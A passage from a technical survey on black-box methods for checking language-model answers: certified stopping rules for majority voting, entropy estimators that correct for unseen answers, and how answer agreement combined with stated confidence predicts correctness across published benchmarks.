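$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{p_1 \log\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2 \log\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}},$$

which is close to $4p_1\log(1/\alpha)/\delta^2$ when the margin is small. The next table sets this bound, for a question with only two answers, beside CITE's results on problems from AIME 2026. The model was Qwen3-30B, which the researchers told to solve each problem in under 100 tokens.

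| Margin | Lower bound for two answers | CITE's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.43 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.39 | 38 | 65 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 242 |
| 0.15 | 252 | 360 |

These averages somewhat understate how many answers are needed. The researchers drew 1,000 answers per problem, took the most frequent one as the target, and then simulated runs by resampling from the pool. The averages therefore leave out the answers needed to find the target, and they include only runs that certified it within 1,024 answers.

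The problem with a margin of 0.39 took almost twice as many replies as the problem with a margin of 0.43. On the 0.39 problem, the model gave only two different answers, so their probabilities were about 0.70 and 0.30. On the 0.43 problem, it gave more than a hundred different answers, which left less probability for the runner-up. A rare runner-up gets few votes, so the target needs fewer votes to outweigh them.

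On one problem the model gave the same wrong answer every time, 243 instead of 393, and CITE certified it after nine replies.

### Other stopping rules

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, proposed a rule that needs no target, the Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC). Before each new reply, the overseer records the leading answer and the runner-up. One e-process bets on the leader against the runner-up, and another bets on the leader against all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both e-processes reach $1/\alpha$. The remaining answers include any not yet seen, so a leader more probable than all of them combined is also more probable than any unseen answer.

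This protection takes many replies when the model scatters its answers. On the AIME problem with a margin of 0.43, CITE certified the mode in every run, but MMC did so in only 2% of runs within 1,024 replies. On the problem with only two answers, MMC needed an average of 53 replies and CITE needed 65. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also describe versions that test the leader separately against several rivals, which makes the remainder smaller.

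MMC's proof also has a gap, which Ota and colleagues point out. The proof covers runs in which the leader is never truly more likely than the runner-up, or never more likely than the remainder. But the true mode can build up capital while it leads, and a less likely answer can then overtake it by luck and inherit that capital. Ota and colleagues close the gap by tracking capital separately for each combination of leader and rivals, which raises the thresholds. In their simulations, the original rule falsely certified an answer in at most 1.4% of runs at a nominal 5% error rate, so the gap may matter little in practice.

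MMC saved a modest number of samples in its authors' own tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave an average of 75 replies per question, of a possible 100, with α at 10%. Its majority answers were right 62.2% of the time, the same as with all 100 replies. Raising α to 40% lowered the average only to 73, which suggests that many questions reached the 100-reply limit at either setting.

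Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also trained the models to agree with themselves more, without using any correct answers. For a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the average number of replies needed from 87 to 61. Its accuracy also rose, from 37% to 81%, but the training rewarded agreement, not correctness, so a model may need few replies because it was trained to be consistent.

Lee and colleagues' method, CONSOL, needs far fewer samples because it stops as soon as one answer leads by three votes. If a question has two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this rule stops after about eight replies on average and picks the less likely answer 23% of the time. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the error falls to 7%. This may be good enough for a majority vote, but it doesn't guarantee that the winning answer to a particular question is the model's most likely one.

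Most of these methods derive from Adaptive Consistency, the 2023 method with a posterior threshold. It starts from a uniform prior and stops when the posterior probability that the leading answer is more likely than the runner-up reaches the threshold. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, tested it on an artificial distribution whose top two answers had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. With a 95% threshold, it found the mode 99.5% of the time and used 24.6 samples on average. With a 70% threshold, it stopped after one sample and found the mode only 50% of the time, because a single reply raises the posterior from 50% to 75% but is the mode only half the time.

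Huang and colleagues replace the uniform prior with knowledge of the distribution's shape. The overseer knows how likely the most common answer is, how likely the second is, and so on, but not which answer is which. If there are two answers with known probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the best rule is to stop when the leader is ahead by at least

$$\frac{\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}}$$

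votes. For 0.6 and 0.4 at 95% confidence this is eight votes, which takes about 37 replies on average. The lower bound for rules that don't know the shape is 149. An overseer who knows the shape only has to decide whether 42 is the 60% answer or the 40% answer. Without that knowledge the overseer also has to rule out an even split, which is half as far from the truth as a reversal. The evidence per reply grows with the square of the distance, so ruling out the even split takes about four times as many replies.

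With many possible answers, the exact posterior takes too long to compute, so Huang and colleagues track only the leader's count, the runner-up's count and the total for everything else. When the shape of the answer distribution is known, this is as efficient as the exact calculation in the limit of very high confidence. Tracking the leader alone can be very inefficient when the shape is uncertain. If the top two answers might have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.10 or of 0.49 and 0.48, the leader's share is nearly the same in both cases, so the overseer needs a huge sample to tell them apart without the runner-up's count, which distinguishes them quickly.

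On the artificial distribution, their rule needed 12.4 samples at 95% confidence, half as many as Adaptive Consistency, and found the mode 96.4% of the time. A real overseer would have to learn the possible shapes of the distribution from other questions. Huang and colleagues tried this on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They used 70% of the questions to learn the shapes and the rest for testing. At 95% confidence, the rule stopped after a single reply from Qwen-2.5-72B on every question. That reply was the mode 95.3% of the time, so the rule met its target on average, but the overseer could not tell whether the model would nearly always give the same answer to a question or was almost evenly split between its top answers.

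| Rule | What it certifies | What it needs to know | Unanimous replies at 5% | Average samples in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITE | The target is the mode | A target chosen without the counted replies | 9 | 114 on AIME 2026 (Qwen3-30B) |
| MMC | The leader beats the runner-up and the remainder | Nothing in advance | 7 | 75 of 100 on MATH-500, with α at 10% |
| CONSOL | Nothing at a 5% error rate | Nothing in advance | 3 | 85% fewer tokens than 40 samples on AIME 2024 |
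| Adaptive Consistency | The leader is probably ahead of the runner-up | Uniform prior | 4 | 5 to 8 on CommonsenseQA |
| Optimal Bayesian stopping | The leader is probably the mode | Possible shapes of the answer distribution | 1 or more, depending on the prior | 1 to 5 on CommonsenseQA |

All five rules assume that replies are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The averages come from different models and tasks, so the column for unanimous replies compares the rules more fairly.

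### Why one certified rule needs 53 replies

Mouzouni reaches a much gloomier conclusion about certified stopping. In that paper's rule, the overseer certifies the leading answer after $k$ replies if the observed margin is greater than $3\eta_k$, where

$$\eta_k = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2k(k+1)/\alpha\right)}{2k}}.$$

Even if every reply agrees (an observed margin of 1), the rule can't stop sampling before the 53rd reply at α = 5%. Mouzouni's experiments allowed at most 20 replies per question, so the rule could never have reduced the number of replies. Yet Ota and colleagues report that CITE stopped after about 12 replies on average on a clinical benchmark.

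Most of the gap comes from looser bounds. Mouzouni divides the 5% among all possible values of $k$, so each look gets only a small share. If the overseer fixed the number of replies in advance and looked only once, 17 replies would satisfy the same inequality. An e-process doesn't need to divide the 5%, because Ville's inequality covers all the looks at once.

The factor of three is another source of slack. Mouzouni's proof bounds the error in cumulative shares, which are the combined shares of several answers. A rival's share is the difference between two cumulative shares, so it can be off by $2\eta_k$, and the mode's share by another $\eta_k$. The bound also doesn't account for how little unanimous replies vary. If 42 had a probability of one half, the chance of 17 agreeing replies would be 1 in 131,072, far below the 5% the overseer will accept.

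Mouzouni's rule also has a harder task, because it must certify whichever answer leads in the data, whereas CITE tests an answer named beforehand. But this explains little of the difference between the rules when the replies are unanimous. An overseer can use the first reply to name CITE's target and then discard it, which raises the number of replies needed from nine to ten. Choosing the target this way is a bigger disadvantage when the first reply turns out not to be the mode.

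The average of 12 also reflects an easy set of questions. In the benchmark, ER-REASON, the model has to say how urgent each emergency-room case is and where the patient should go next. Qwen3-30B almost always repeated itself, averaging 1.1 distinct answers per case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was less consistent on the same 72 cases. CITE certified gpt-oss-20b's most common answer within 1,024 replies in 91.5% of runs, and those successful runs needed 128 replies on average.

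Mouzouni's rule requires the 53 replies, but certified stopping in general does not. CITE can stop at the ninth reply with a guarantee. The shortcut used in Mouzouni's experiments can also stop there, but it is uncertified. With a budget of 20 replies, CITE would save replies on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer, but seldom on others.

### Questions that exhaust the budget

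No rule does well on near ties. In one of the simulations by Ota and colleagues, the mode had a probability of 0.12 and the runner-up 0.11, with 500 possible answers. After 2,048 replies, CITE had certified the mode in 0.6% of runs and MMC in 6.2%. In another simulation the probabilities were 0.06 and 0.05, with 10,000 possible answers, and the figures were 0.2% and 7.8%.

Better rules would not help much. The sharper lower bound implies that any rule with a 5% guarantee needs at least 13,800 replies on average in the first simulation and 6,600 in the second. At two cents per reply, one question in the first simulation would cost at least \$276 on average.

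Widely scattered answers are less of an obstacle if the mode is much more likely than the second most likely answer. In a simulation with 1,000 possible answers, where those two had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.2, CITE certified the mode in every run, after an average of 259 replies. MMC almost never did, because the mode was less likely than all the other answers combined. Real questions can be harder. On ten olympiad-level science problems, gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 distinct answers per problem, and within 1,024 replies CITE certified the mode in 48% of runs and MMC in 20%. An overseer who sees that many distinct answers should first check whether the canonicalization has split one answer into several.

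Ota and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's confidence, which can widen the margin. In an artificial test where the less common answers also had lower confidence, modest weighting cut the average from 235 replies to 142. With real models, weighting reduced gpt-oss-20b's average on AIME from 177 replies to 127, but on the science problems it lowered the share of runs certified within 1,024 replies from 48% to 43%. The weights came from token probabilities, so a black-box overseer would have to use stated confidence instead, which the experiments didn't test. Weighting also changes what the certificate means, because an answer can win the weighted vote without being the one the model gives most often.

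When two answers are nearly tied, the overseer can certify them as a pair. An extension of CITE tests whether every answer in a chosen set is more likely than every answer outside it. With the fixed bets used above, 24 replies split evenly between 42 and 43 are enough to certify that these are the two most likely answers, even though thousands might not settle which of the two is more likely. The pair can help a person who has to check the answer. Across the models that Huang and colleagues tested on CommonsenseQA, the correct answer was the mode on 87.6% of questions and one of the top two on 93.3%.

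For everything else, the overseer needs a cap on the number of replies. On AIME 2026 with Qwen3-30B, CITE certified the mode in 72% of runs within 64 replies, in 78% within 128 and in 94% within 1,024. Raising the cap sixteenfold, from 64 to 1,024, therefore settled only another 22% of runs. A question that reaches the cap without a certified mode remains undecided.

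## Estimating how varied the answers are from a few samples

An overseer sometimes learns more from how varied a model's answers are than from which answer is most common. Suppose a model explains why a shipment was late and has a dozen explanations to choose from, none with a probability above 15%. Confirming which one is most common could take thousands of replies, and the model would still give a different explanation at least 85% of the time. The overseer can instead estimate how varied the explanations are, compare this across questions, and send the questions with the most varied answers to a person.

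Varied answers to the same question can be a warning sign. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, given the same prompt, sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. They call wrong answers that vary arbitrarily confabulations, and detect them with semantic entropy, which is entropy computed over meanings instead of wordings.

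Their procedure drew ten replies per question and grouped replies that entailed each other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. It then computed the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

The standard version weights each group by the probabilities of its token sequences. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, therefore classes it as a gray-box method, meaning that it needs access to more than text. Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discrete version that uses only each group's share of the replies, and it performed about as well. An overseer who sees only text can use the discrete version, but ten replies are a small sample for estimating entropy.

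### Why raw counts give too low an entropy

Suppose a question has eight equally likely meanings, so the true entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. An overseer who draws two replies sees the same meaning twice with probability 1/8, which gives an estimate of 0, and two different meanings otherwise, which gives 1 bit. The expected estimate is 0.875 bits. For $n$ replies and $K$ equally likely meanings it is

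$$E[\hat H] = \log_2 n - \frac{K}{n}\sum_{c=2}^{n}\binom{n}{c}\left(\frac1K\right)^{c}\left(1-\frac1K\right)^{n-c} c\log_2 c.$$

| Equally likely meanings | True entropy (bits) | Expected estimate, 2 replies | 5 replies | 10 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.46 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

Part of the shortfall comes from meanings that have not appeared, which add nothing to the estimate. Ten replies miss about two of the eight meanings on average. The rest comes from chance differences in how often the other meanings appear, because uneven shares have lower entropy than even ones.

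The shortfall is larger for questions with more meanings, so small samples also make questions look more alike. The true entropies of the last two questions in the table differ by 1 bit. The expected estimates differ by 0.64 bits with ten replies and by only 0.13 bits with two.

### Correcting for meanings that have not appeared

A sample's missing mass is the total probability of all the meanings absent from it, and its coverage is the remaining probability. (CITE's upper bound concerned only the most likely unseen answer.) The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of replies whose meaning appeared exactly once. If we treat each reply in turn as new and compare it with the others, its meaning is new only if no other reply shares it. The share of such replies therefore estimates how often a new reply would bring a new meaning. This estimates the missing mass for a sample of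 $n-1$ replies rather than $n$, but McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that the bias is at most $1/n$.

Suppose we sample ten replies to the question whose answers have eight possible meanings, and six meanings appear 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The raw counts give an entropy of 2.45 bits. Three meanings appeared only once in the ten replies, so the estimated missing mass is 0.3 and the estimated coverage $\hat C$ is 0.7. The true coverage is 0.75, since six of the eight equally likely meanings have appeared.

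The Chao–Shen estimator, which ecologists developed to measure the diversity of species, uses this coverage in two steps. It first multiplies each observed share $\hat p_i$ by $\hat C$, which leaves room for the missing mass. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in the sample at all:

$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C\hat p_i \log_2(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}.$$

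| Replies with the meaning | Number of such meanings | Scaled share | Chance of appearing in ten replies | Contribution of each (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 | 91% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.14 | 78% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.52 |

A meaning with a probability of 0.07 appears in only about half of all samples of ten answers. For each such meaning in the sample, there is probably another that the overseer missed, so the formula counts each observed one almost twice. The contributions add up to 3.10 bits, close to the true value of 3.

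The match is partly luck. McCabe and Huang found that Chao–Shen estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, and no entropy estimator is unbiased in general. The formula is also undefined when every reply has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero and each term becomes zero divided by zero. With eight equally likely meanings, this happens in about 20% of five-reply samples. If all the replies share one meaning, the estimate is zero with or without the correction.

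### Estimating the number of meanings

An overseer can also estimate how many meanings the model might produce by dividing the number already seen by the Good–Turing coverage, which gives 6/0.7, or 8.6, in the example. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) derive this formula by defining coverage as the share of possible meanings that have appeared. This share equals the combined probability of those meanings if all meanings are equally likely, but otherwise the two can differ widely. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, a sample containing only the main answer covers 90% of the probability but only one of the eleven meanings.

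McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing figure with an estimate that Lin, Trivedi and Sun published in 2024. That method treats the replies as points in a network and links each pair with a weight equal to the average probability, over both directions, that one entails the other. It then computes

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_i),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are connected. If the replies fall into $k$ cleanly separated groups, $U$ equals $k$. Partial resemblance between groups gives a fraction. The overseer needs a model that judges entailment, but no access to the inside of the model under test.

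$U$ can be lower than the number of meanings already seen, and the Good–Turing estimate is infinite when every reply has a different meaning. The hybrid estimator therefore uses $U$ alone in that case and the larger of the two otherwise. To get a corrected entropy, McCabe and colleagues divide the number of meanings seen by the hybrid estimate and use the result as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

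The test used ten replies per question, five open-weight models of at most 12 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set, the mean squared error was 1.04 for raw counts, 0.70 for Chao–Shen and 0.51 for the hybrid, which had the lowest error in every combination. The reference value was an entropy computed from 100 replies and their sequence probabilities. It is probably somewhat low because it has no correction for unseen meanings.

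SENECA starts with a possible value $m$ for the missing mass. It shrinks the observed shares until they add up to $1-m$, divides $m$ equally among the estimated number of unseen meanings, and calculates how much probability a sample of $n$ replies would miss on average under that distribution. Its estimate is the value of $m$ that equals this average. For the ten replies above, with two unseen meanings, the estimate is about 0.246, compared with a true missing mass of 0.25 and a Good–Turing estimate of 0.3. In practice, the overseer would also have to estimate the number of unseen meanings.

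McCabe and Huang compared SENECA with seven other estimators on 72 artificial distributions, using ten samples each time. For distributions with more than ten categories, the typical error was about 1.18 nats with raw counts, 0.69 with Chao–Shen and 0.52 with SENECA (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With ten categories or fewer, the errors were 0.35, 0.29 and 0.28, so the choice of correction matters mainly when the answers are widely scattered.

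### Why a better entropy estimate finds few extra errors

McCabe and Huang also used the estimators to detect wrong answers from five language models. SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimators all beat raw counts, but their overall AUROCs differed by at most about 0.00055. Estimating the number of meanings with $U$ worked better than any of them. McCabe and colleagues had earlier also ranked $U$ among the best methods.

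A correction can raise the AUROC only by changing how the questions rank, and small samples allow few changes. Two replies either agree or differ, so any estimator that uses only the counts and scores differing replies higher has exactly the same AUROC as raw counts. The same is true for three replies, which can all agree, split two to one or all differ, if the estimator gives more varied replies higher scores. Larger samples allow more patterns, but most estimators rank them in a similar order.

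How replies are grouped can matter more. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found faults in the tools that researchers use to compare replies. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. A general-purpose sentence encoder made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare only the fact that the question asks for. With this encoder, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method without it.

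Corrections for unseen meanings can amplify grouping errors. In the arithmetic example, treating "42", "42.0" and "forty-two" as different answers raises the raw entropy by 0.80 bits and the Chao–Shen estimate by 1.16 bits, from 1.45 to 2.61. The Chao–Shen estimate rises more because each spurious group with a single reply looks like evidence of further unseen answers. An overseer should therefore check the grouping before applying a correction.

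No correction based on counts can rank questions on which all the replies agree. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions, usually with ten replies per question. Among the questions a model answered with a hallucination, the share whose replies all fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous trivia to 99% on financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, raw semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, which the hybrid correction changed by at most 0.03 on any set.

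Some of those single groups may have contained different answers. Pawar and colleagues grouped replies by the similarity of their embeddings, with a threshold of 0.90 for the financial summaries. The contradictory pairs that Hoche and colleagues tested with another encoder had an average similarity of 0.91. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, a measure that uses the degree of similarity between replies without grouping them had an AUROC of 0.75, while raw semantic entropy was no better than chance. This supports the possibility that the groups hid differences. With GPT-4.1-mini, the same measure had an AUROC of only 0.47 on that set, so an overseer would have to test it on each model.

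### Sampling until the estimate is precise

All these methods start from a fixed number of replies. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian estimate that also indicates when to stop. Suppose first that the overseer knows there are $K$ possible meanings. A Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible each way of dividing the probability among them is. It has one parameter per meaning, which starts at $\alpha = 0.5$ and goes up by 1 with each reply that has that meaning. Every possible division has an entropy, so the belief about the division implies a belief about the entropy $h$. With counts $c_j$ that add up to $N$, its mean is

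$$E[h] = \psi(A+1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{A}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1), \qquad A = K\alpha+N,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits. A longer formula gives the variance.

For the ten replies with counts of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, setting $K$ to its true value of 8 gives a mean of 2.46 bits and a standard deviation of 0.20 bits. The formula includes the two unseen meanings, but the mean is barely higher than the raw estimate of 2.45 bits because the prior pulls it down. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the prior favors uneven distributions, and the average entropy under it is 2.12 bits.

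A real overseer doesn't know $K$. Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions to estimate how common each number of meanings is. They then average their estimate over the possible values of $K$ and add to the variance the disagreement between the estimates for different values. This requires no labels, but their training questions had 100 stored replies each. At two cents per reply, an overseer would spend \$400 on those 20,000 replies before the first real question.

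The intended stopping rule is to keep sampling until

$$\mathrm{Var}[h] \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest variance the overseer will accept. The paper prints the inequality the other way round, in both the text and the algorithm, which would end sampling while the estimate was still imprecise. Its explanation fits only the version above: a larger $\gamma$ means accepting a rougher estimate and therefore needing fewer replies. The rule lets the overseer stop early on easy questions and spend more on hard ones. Averaged across datasets, Ciosek and colleagues report that their method needed only 59% as many replies as the original approach for the same AUROC.

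### How much of the saving needs token probabilities

The method that achieved the 59% also uses the probability of each sampled sequence. If the model gives the exact wording "It's Paris." with probability 0.6, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.6. The method rules out every way of dividing the probability among meanings that violates such a limit. Ciosek and colleagues call this step "key to obtaining good empirical results", but they report no test of the method without it.

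Their results with a fixed number of replies allow a partial check. The table gives average AUROCs over three models and four datasets.

| Replies per question | Bayesian estimate with sequence probabilities | Raw counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

With one reply, the counts are the same for every question, so the whole advantage comes from the sequence probabilities. With two replies, the advantage still comes entirely from the sequence probabilities, because an estimator based only on counts could not rank the questions differently from raw counts. With five replies, using the counts better might help, but the total advantage is only about 0.02.

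A black-box overseer therefore can't rely on the 59% figure. It may still get part of the saving by using the variance to direct extra replies to the harder questions, but nobody has measured how much.

### What a variance threshold guarantees

If the overseer's questions vary in the way the prior describes, the average squared error of the estimates is at most $\gamma$, however often the overseer checked before stopping. The squared error on a single question can be much larger. In the example, an overseer with a threshold of 0.05 squared bits would have stopped by the tenth reply, since the variance was 0.04. The estimate was 2.46 bits, which is 2.7 standard deviations below the true entropy of 3 bits.

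The betting test described earlier can instead show that the answers are varied, with a controlled error rate. The overseer sorts fresh replies into pairs and bets that the two meanings in each pair will differ. If two replies agree with probability $q$, the entropy is at least $-\log_2 q$, so it is above 1 bit whenever $q$ is below one half. With the uniform mixture and a 5% limit on false certification, showing that $q$ is below one half takes seven differing pairs in a row, or 14 replies. The test needs no prior over the number of meanings.

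No similar test can certify that the entropy is low unless the overseer can limit the number of possible meanings. A tiny probability divided among enough meanings can add any amount of entropy, and a finite sample may well miss all of them.

The overseer needs labels to know how often an alarm would be false, even with a precise entropy or a certified lower limit. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) sets the false-alarm rate at 10% and calibrates its tests on 2,000 questions that the model answered without hallucinating. At that rate, semantic entropy computed from 20 replies caught 81% of the hallucinations in one setting and 93% in another.

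## How well agreement and stated confidence predict correctness

An overseer with labelled questions can check whether a model is right more often when it repeats an answer or claims to be sure of it. Del and colleagues did this for three mid-sized open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, which was trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used 17 tasks of 60 to 1,351 questions each. Three tasks were in mathematics and eight in other technical subjects such as physics, biology and economics. The other six, which they call humanities, include law, history and business.

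Each model answered every question ten times, and each reply contained a full chain of reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence. To find out what $K$ samples are worth, the researchers repeatedly drew $K$ of the ten replies at random and computed three scores. One was agreement. Another was the average stated confidence $c_i$ of the replies that gave the most frequent answer $\hat a$:

$$\text{stated} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat a} c_i,$$

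where $m$ is the number of those replies.

The third score mixes the two, with equal weights unless otherwise noted:

$$\text{mix} = \lambda\cdot\text{agreement} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{stated}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

In the arithmetic example, agreement was 0.7 and stated confidence 0.9, so the mix is 0.8. The table gives the average AUROC of each score over the three models.

| Subject | Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
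|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Agreement | 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Mix | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other technical subjects | Agreement | 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Mix | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Agreement | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
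| | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Mix | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

A single reply always agrees with itself, so agreement has an AUROC of 0.5 at one sample. In all three groups of subjects, combining agreement with stated confidence predicted correctness better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight.

### Why two samples of the mix are enough to win

With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5. Suppose the two replies match on a share $a$ of the questions the model gets right and a share $b$ of those it gets wrong. The AUROC is then

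$$\frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2},$$

so the 0.666 for technical subjects means that matching replies were 33 percentage points more common on questions the models got right. This is useful information, but it leaves many questions tied. If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 57%, agreement ranks 39% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly and 6% the wrong way round. It ties the other 56%.

Stated confidence can break those ties. If it ranks the tied pairs correctly 74% of the time, matching its single-sample AUROC in these subjects, the combined AUROC would be 0.39 + 0.56 × 0.74, or about 0.80. Del and colleagues measured 0.802, which is consistent with stated confidence being about as informative among tied questions as it is in general.

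Taking more samples of a single signal doesn't help as much. More replies show which answers vary, but if the model's answer to each of two questions never changes, agreement can't show which answer is more likely to be correct. Averaging more confidence statements removes some noise from the model's self-assessment, but it can't correct for a model that is consistently too sure of a wrong answer.

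The exact weights hardly matter. With equal weights and two samples, a disagreement lowers the mix by 0.25, as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence. If the model's confidences all lie between 80 and 100, any weight $\lambda$ on agreement above about 0.29 produces the same ranking, with every question whose replies match above every question whose replies differ. Del and colleagues found nearly the same AUROC over a wide range of weights, and it fell clearly only when one of the signals had almost no weight.

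The gains shrink quickly after two samples. In the technical subjects, going from one sample with stated confidence alone to two samples with the mix of agreement and stated confidence adds 0.064 to the AUROC, and the next six samples together add 0.018. Mathematics gains more from those six samples, 0.042. Del and colleagues partly explain the shrinking gains by noting that the rank correlation between agreement and stated confidence rises with more samples, so the two signals increasingly duplicate each other. The correlation is lowest in mathematics, where the mix helps most.

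The second sample helps the overseer judge when to trust the answer, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. If two replies differ, the overseer has to pick one at random, which is right no more often than a single reply. In the technical subjects, accuracy was 79.1% with one or two samples and 81.0% with eight.

### Where the recipe fails

With two samples, the mix beat either signal alone with eight samples on 14 of the 17 tasks. One exception was GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where eight samples of stated confidence did better by 0.005. Another was law, where stated confidence was little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.574 from one sample and 0.594 from eight. The mix reached 0.654 in law with two samples, while agreement alone reached 0.668 with eight.

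The remaining exception is AIME, the mathematics competition, where agreement reached an AUROC of 0.900 with eight samples and the mix reached 0.895 with two. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 60 problems and gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of them, so its AUROC depended on two or three wrong answers. The AUROC for its single-sample stated confidence was 0.576, with a standard deviation of 0.211.

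Agreement can also be a poor predictor of correctness on a task that looks easy. Qwen3-30B was right about 95% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but the AUROC of its agreement was only 0.570 with two samples and 0.597 with eight. When the model made a mistake, it usually repeated the same mistake in other samples.

Long reasoning seems to make agreement less informative. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort, using the same total number of tokens, on mathematics, physics and psychology. At high effort, agreement was much worse at ranking answers by correctness, while stated confidence still ranked them well. This may be because the model tries several answers within one long chain of reasoning and discards all but one, so its final answers vary less.

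The wording of the confidence request also matters, though less than taking a second sample. In their main prompt, Del and colleagues asked the model to reflect on how certain it was. In a separate comparison, asking only for an answer and a confidence gave an AUROC of 0.732 in mathematics, against 0.694 for the main prompt, but did slightly worse in the humanities. They also had the model read and rate its own reasoning in a second pass. The best version of this reached 0.738 in mathematics, far below the mix, and an overseer who sees only final answers can't use it because it requires access to the reasoning.

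None of the three models was a frontier model. An overseer of a larger model can start with two samples and a mix of agreement and stated confidence, but needs labelled questions to check whether this works for that model.

### Why a good ranking is not a probability

Two matching replies with a stated confidence of 0.9 get a combined score of 0.95 when agreement and confidence are weighted equally. This doesn't mean the answer has a 95% chance of being right, because the equal weights are a convention. If $\lambda$, the weight on agreement, were 0.8, the same replies would score 0.98. Halving every score would also leave the AUROC unchanged, since it depends only on how the answers are ranked. An overseer can use the ranking to decide which answers to check first, but not to estimate how many of the unchecked ones will be wrong.

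With labels, the overseer can translate a score into a probability by counting how often answers with that score were right. The translation holds only for the number of samples used to make it. Suppose a model always gives the same answer on 80% of questions, and 95% of those answers are right. On the other 20% it alternates at random between a right and a wrong answer. The meaning of unanimous agreement then depends on $K$:

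| Samples per question | Share of questions with unanimous replies | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 81% | 94% |
| 10 | 80% | 95% |

With two samples, half of the unstable questions get matching replies by chance, compared with almost none with ten. An overseer who calibrated with ten samples and then switched to two would still read an agreement of 1 as a 95% chance of being right, but the error rate among such answers would double from 5% to 10%.

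Temperature changes the score too. A temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token, and that token is "yes" with probability 0.8 at temperature 1, the probability rises to 0.91 at temperature 0.6. The expected agreement rises although the model itself is unchanged. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at temperature 1 and the other two models at 0.6, as the developers recommend, so an agreement of 0.9 may mean different things for different models. Mouzouni therefore treats each calibration result as specific to one model and one set of sampling settings, including whether extended reasoning is on.

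The overseer therefore has to calibrate again after changing the budget or the settings. This takes new samples but no new labels if the labels come from an answer key. If a person judges each answer by hand, they also have to judge any answer that did not appear before.

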